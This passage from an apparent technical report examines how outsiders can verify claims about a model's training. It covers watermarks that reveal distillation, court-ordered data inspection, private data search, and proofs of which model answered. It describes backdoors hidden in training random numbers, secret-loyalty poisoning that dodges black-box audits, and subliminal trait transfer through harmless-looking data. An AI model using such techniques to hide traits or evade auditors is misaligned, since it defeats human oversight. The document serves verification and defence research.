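### Training on another model's outputs

The order test is for detecting copied weights. In the dispute over Kimi K3, the White House official accused Moonshot of copying outputs, and proving that requires a different kind of evidence. K3's frequent outputs that identify it as Claude are only a hint, as a high membership score would be.

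A watermark could provide better evidence that a model was trained on another model's output. As the original model generates text, the program uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green and a red half at every position, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but a model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference, which is why researchers call such a watermark radioactive.

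If the suspect model's weights are open, the owner of the key can test it. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes a test in which the owner feeds watermarked text into the model and counts how often the most probable next token is green. Suppose 5,200 of 10,000 predictions are green. Without the watermark's influence, the expected number is 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. The result is four standard deviations above that, and a count at least this high would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

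In the tests of *TextSeal* (2026), all three watermarks passed to a 3-billion-parameter model trained on another model's solutions to mathematics problems. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports chance probabilities as low as 10⁻³⁰ in a favourable scenario. It also finds that simply counting green tokens in a large amount of the suspect model's own text works badly, because the model's preference for them appears only after word sequences that occurred in the watermarked data.

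*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) uses a pattern chosen to be as easy as possible for a model trained on the text to learn. *Watermark Basins* (2026) proposes a test for verifiers who can only query the model. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a mark passes to a model that receives only another model's scores for its answers. This could happen in reinforcement learning if a developer used a rival's model as the judge. The mark remained detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more.

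Anthropic published an explanation of Claude's text watermark in August 2026, a month after the release of Moonshot's K3. If the Claude outputs that Moonshot allegedly collected were already watermarked, Anthropic could test K3 for traces of the watermark, because K3 is an open model. A positive result would be more convincing if Anthropic had committed to the watermark key beforehand, since someone who can try millions of keys will find one that seems to fit. Anthropic should also test other models trained on recent web pages, since those pages may contain some of Claude's answers too.

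### Inspection by court order

A rights holder who sues can ask the court to order the developer to open its training data to inspection. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Wei and colleagues note that a key part of its evidence was that ChatGPT could reproduce long passages of its articles. During the case, OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers search its training data on virtual machines it provided. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from one of these machines, though they did not claim this was deliberate.

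*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from recent court orders that records of how people use a model also count as evidence, and that courts will examine what developers delete. How much access courts should grant is still debated. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) considers a hypothetical publisher whose articles a model has reproduced. It predicts that a request for the full dataset or the weights would fail, because the benefit to the publisher would be small compared with the risk to the developer. A likely compromise is a limited search for the publisher's web addresses or for short sequences of words from its articles.

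Such a search can find a single article among billions, which no statistical test can do reliably. But it covers only the files that the developer produces, and it doesn't show that the model was trained on them. The court relies on the threat of penalties to deter the developer from hiding evidence. A commitment published before training would add a technical check, because the lawyers could confirm that they were searching the dataset the developer had committed to. Even if they find the work, the court still has to decide whether the use was lawful.

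### Which part of the declaration an outsider can test

These tests mostly concern D in the claim W = A(D, r), and they are much better at refuting a claim than at confirming it. A recited chapter or a recognised marker can contradict a developer's claim that it didn't use a work. A negative result means little for a single document, because even the nearly ideal test on OLMo missed 96% of the documents inserted once. It means more for a collection. The test with 13 matched pairs would miss one collection in five, and by the same formula 30 pairs would miss about 1%, but only with a reference model that outsiders can rarely get.

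The tests reveal little about the algorithm A. The order test can show that a model's starting weights came from a known run, which would refute a claim that the developer trained the model from scratch. None of the tests can determine the optimizer, the learning rate or the number of steps. Even proof that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable's outputs wouldn't refute the company's claim about its own optimizer and network design, since a developer can use its own optimizer and design to train on another model's outputs.

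## From a verified training record to the deployed model

Suppose the developer of the example run has cooperated fully, and the verifier is satisfied that the declared data and algorithm produced the final weights. Someone still has to judge whether the 2 trillion training tokens are acceptable, although the developer wants to keep them secret. People who send questions to the developer's servers also need some assurance that the answers come from the verified weights.

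### Searching data that stays private

A random sample of 1,000 documents would almost certainly miss a rare topic. A search program can go through every document instead, and the verifier doesn't have to see any of them. The research group EleutherAI demonstrated this together with OpenMined, whose software library PySyft passes programs and results between the two sides. EleutherAI played the developer and hosted the data. The procedure was as follows:

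1. The outside evaluator studies mock data, which has the same structure as the real data but none of its private content.
2. The evaluator writes a search program and tests it on the mock data.
3. The developer reads the program and either approves it or asks for changes.
4. The approved program runs on the real data, which the developer continues to host.
5. The developer inspects the results before releasing them.

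The evaluator asked whether the data contained information about the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and RSV (a common respiratory virus). These three microbes stood in for more dangerous ones. The dataset had more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web pages, plus a private collection from the UK's AI Safety Institute with many texts about the three microbes. The program looked for documents that often used a search term found in few other documents.

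Because EleutherAI knew which documents were relevant, it could measure the search's precision (the share of flagged documents that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that were flagged).

| Search term | Documents flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 0.01% | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 0.03% | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 0.03% | 21% | 57% |

The search flagged about 60 documents. The evaluator received a summary of the results but none of the documents. "Subtilis" probably worked best because people rarely write it any other way. Many of the documents the search missed described products and laboratory reagents.

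OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* says the project took several months but gives no cost. Searching the data would take little computing even for the example run, since one processor core could read its 8 TB in a few hours. Checking the results by hand would take far longer. If a search flagged 0.03% of 2 billion documents, the developer would need 10,000 hours to inspect all 600,000 at a minute each. The two sides would therefore probably have to agree to use automatic counts and inspect only a small sample of the flagged documents.

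The demonstration did not show how the evaluator can be sure that the approved program ran on the promised data. With a commitment to the dataset, the program could first recompute the root of the Merkle tree and stop if it differed from the published one. Attestation could confirm which program produced the result. The evaluator also can't measure recall on data it can't see, so it has to test its search beforehand on its own documents.

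### Harmless-looking data that passes on a trait

Monitoring the training data can reveal things that questioning the model does not. In the secret-loyalty experiment mentioned earlier, questioning the models mostly failed, but a monitor reading samples of the training data could pick out poisoned examples (Lamerton and Roger, 2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*).

However, this works only if the harmful examples look harmful. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) reported that language models can pass on behavioural traits through hidden signals in data. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker could use such methods to create data that evades monitoring entirely. They also cite research on backdoors that emerge from individually harmless training examples.

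A calculation shows how neutral data can transfer a trait between two models that start from the same weights. Take a model with two weights, whose output for an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Let its output for (0, 1) measure the strength of an unwanted trait, and let (2, 1) be a neutral question.

1. Both models start with the weights (1, 1). Someone trains the first model, the teacher, to have the trait. Its weights become (1, 2), and its output for (0, 1) rises from 1 to 2.
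2. The teacher answers the neutral question with 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. The second model, the student, would have answered 3.
3. The student trains on the teacher's answer. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, its weights become (1.2, 1.1).
4. The student's output for (0, 1) has risen from 1 to 1.1.

The student has picked up a little of the trait, although its training data consisted of one neutral question and the answer 4.

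The same reasoning applies to larger models as long as the changes are small. Let δ be the change in the teacher's weights, made by one gradient step that strengthens the trait. Let J contain the rate at which the model's answer to the neutral question changes with each weight. The teacher's and student's answers then differ by about J · δ, so training moves the student's weights by η(J · δ)J. To see whether this movement goes in the same direction as δ, multiply the two:

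δ · η(J · δ)J = η(J · δ)².

Because a square can't be negative, the student moves partly in the direction that strengthened the trait in the teacher, unless J · δ is exactly zero.

This guarantee depends on the shared starting point. If the student had started at (3, 0), it would have answered the neutral question with 6. Training on the answer 4 would have moved its weights to (2.6, −0.2), and its output for (0, 1) would have fallen from 0 to −0.2, away from the teacher's 2.

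The calculation doesn't show how strongly a large language model would pick up a trait from a realistic amount of data. But it gives a verifier a reason to ask which model wrote any synthetic data, and to be most careful if that model has the same starting weights as the one in training. If an earlier version of the developer's model wrote 1% of the example run's data, the verifier should ask how the developer trained that version, even if those 20 billion tokens look harmless.

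### A backdoor in the random numbers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for certain simple models, a developer can also use exactly the agreed data and algorithm and still hide a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. Someone with the secret key to the backdoor could slightly change an application, perhaps only the last digits of the amount, and the model would approve it. The bank could examine the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training, but no feasible computation would distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard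 as cryptographers believe.

One of the models compares each input with many random waves. Each wave contributes the value

cos(2π(g · x + b)),

where x is the input, g is a random direction and b is a random offset. Training only decides how much each wave counts towards the answer. A dishonest developer chooses a secret change s and picks directions for which g · s is always close to half of an odd number, such as 0.5 or 2.5. Adding s to an input then shifts every wave by half a turn, give or take whole turns. If g · x + b was 0.1, the wave's value changes from 0.81 to −0.81. Every other wave changes sign too, so the model's decision flips. To anyone who doesn't know s, the directions look like ordinary random numbers.

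The bank might try to remove the backdoor by training the model a little further. But Goldwasser and colleagues show how a developer can make the signature-based backdoors described earlier survive further training. The bank could also add random noise to every application before the model sees it. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret change is, and a developer that knows the amount of noise can prepare a larger change.

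It is better to take control of the random numbers away from the developer. With the jointly chosen seed described earlier, the developer can't insert directions it prepared in advance. Trying many seeds wouldn't help either, because the chance that one produces directions with a suitable hidden pattern is negligible. Goldwasser and colleagues also mention that the verifier could supply the random numbers, or the developer could prove that it drew them correctly.

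A fair seed doesn't prevent a backdoor that comes from the data or the training program. If the committed dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, the model will probably learn the backdoor from them in almost any order. The seed also doesn't cover random choices made elsewhere, such as when the developer filters the data before committing to it, or when the model generates answers during reinforcement learning. The developer would have to derive those choices from a fair seed too.

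Goldwasser and colleagues consider verified training a remedy only for customers who specify the whole procedure and pay someone else for computing power. The task is much harder if the other party also contributes expertise. Regulators of leading laboratories face this harder task because the laboratories choose their own data, network design and algorithm.

A developer can add a signature-based backdoor to any finished model, even without the training data. Comparing the model's hash with the last hash in the training record would reveal the change, but only if the verifier can examine the copy that answers users.

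### Proving which model answered

If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can hash them. But many models run only on a company's servers, and users see nothing except the answers. The company could save money by passing some questions to a smaller model, or an intruder could alter the answers on the way. With attestation, the server could report which weights it has loaded, but users would have to trust the hardware. A proof of inference avoids this by showing mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer. (Inference means running a finished model.)

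Such proofs used to require far too much computation. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from a model with 400 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that can prove about 110 tokens a second from the same model on one GPU, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds.

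FlashProve works in three stages:

1. The provider computes a commitment to the weights, which serves as the model's fingerprint. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Each user downloads 6.5 MB once.
2. After the model has answered a request, a GPU produces a proof that links the fingerprint, the question and the answer.
3. The user checks the proof on an ordinary processor, without seeing the weights.

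Producing the proof afterwards saves time because all the tokens are already known. The program can process them together, as a model does when it reads a user's prompt, and can prove several requests at once. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 111 tokens a second for a batch of 24 requests, compared with 17 for a single request.

The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, so FlashProve only has to prove the calculations that use those 17 billion. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives most of the other measurements.

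| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds with 24 processor threads, 21 seconds with one |
| Equipment for producing proofs | One H100 GPU, 24 processor cores, 290 GB of memory |
| GPU time compared with ordinary prompt processing | About 70 to 95 times as much |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the proof for one such request costs about half a cent. Proving every answer would be expensive for a company with millions of users, but it isn't necessary. If the company used another model for 1% of requests, proofs for 300 randomly chosen requests would have a 95% chance of exposing this and would cost less than $2. The company would have to store every question and answer until the requests were chosen, and whoever checked the proofs would read the chosen conversations. A regulator could avoid this by sending its own questions, but then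 the company might recognise them and use the right model only for the regulator.

### Answers that don't match the proof

FlashProve has the same rounding problem as proofs of training. It covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the most probable next token. Companies normally run models in floating-point arithmetic and often sample from several likely tokens.

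Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a comparison of 192 stored answers from ordinary floating-point inference with the whole-number model's first choice at each token. None of the answers matched at every token. The two versions could still behave similarly. If they agreed on 99% of tokens, a 500-token answer would match in full only 0.7% of the time.

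FlashProve can also apply a looser rule that allows some deviation from the first choice, but passing it doesn't prove how the provider generated an answer. If the limits are generous, an answer from a cheaper model might pass. A provider that wants exact proofs therefore has to answer users with the whole-number version and give up random sampling.

Users should also check how much of the answer a proof covers. Ticong reports that the main speed test checked only one generated token per request. Checking every token did not measurably change the speed, so a provider has little reason to leave any out.

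Other limits make the prototype unsuitable for a commercial chatbot. Infobae reports that the question and answer together can't exceed 1,024 tokens, far fewer than a normal conversation uses. The method works only for mixture-of-experts models, so it couldn't be used for the example model if that model uses every weight for every token. It hides the weights but not the network's design, and the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. Anthropic has not announced any plan to use FlashProve in its Claude services.

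The software needs checking too. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. These proofs cover a slow verifier written in Lean. The fast C++ verifier gave the same result on every test proof, but the Lean proofs don't cover it. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic also doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly, so someone has to compare them by hand.

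### From the training record to the fingerprint

A valid proof shows that an answer came from the fingerprinted weights, but doesn't show how anyone trained them. The FlashProve test, for example, used a version of Meta's model that someone else had compressed to 4 bits per weight, so even a complete record of Meta's training run would end with a different file from the one tested.

The developer and the verifier could connect the two on a cluster that both trust:

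1. The cluster loads the final checkpoint and compares its hash with the last one in the verified training record.
2. It runs a declared program that converts the weights to the version that will answer users. The verifier has read this program.
3. It computes the fingerprint of the converted weights.
4. The verifier publishes the fingerprint, and the weights never leave the cluster.

Users should get the fingerprint from the verifier or another party they trust. If they accept it from the company that answers their questions, the company can give them the fingerprint of any model it likes, and every proof will be valid.

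The user also needs to know the complete input. Companies usually put their own instructions in front of a user's question, and these can change the answer considerably. The company would have to disclose its instructions or let a trusted party check the proof.

Each update to the model changes the weights and requires a new fingerprint. If the update involved further training, the verifier also needs a record of that training. Without it, the verifier cannot link the new version to the verified run.
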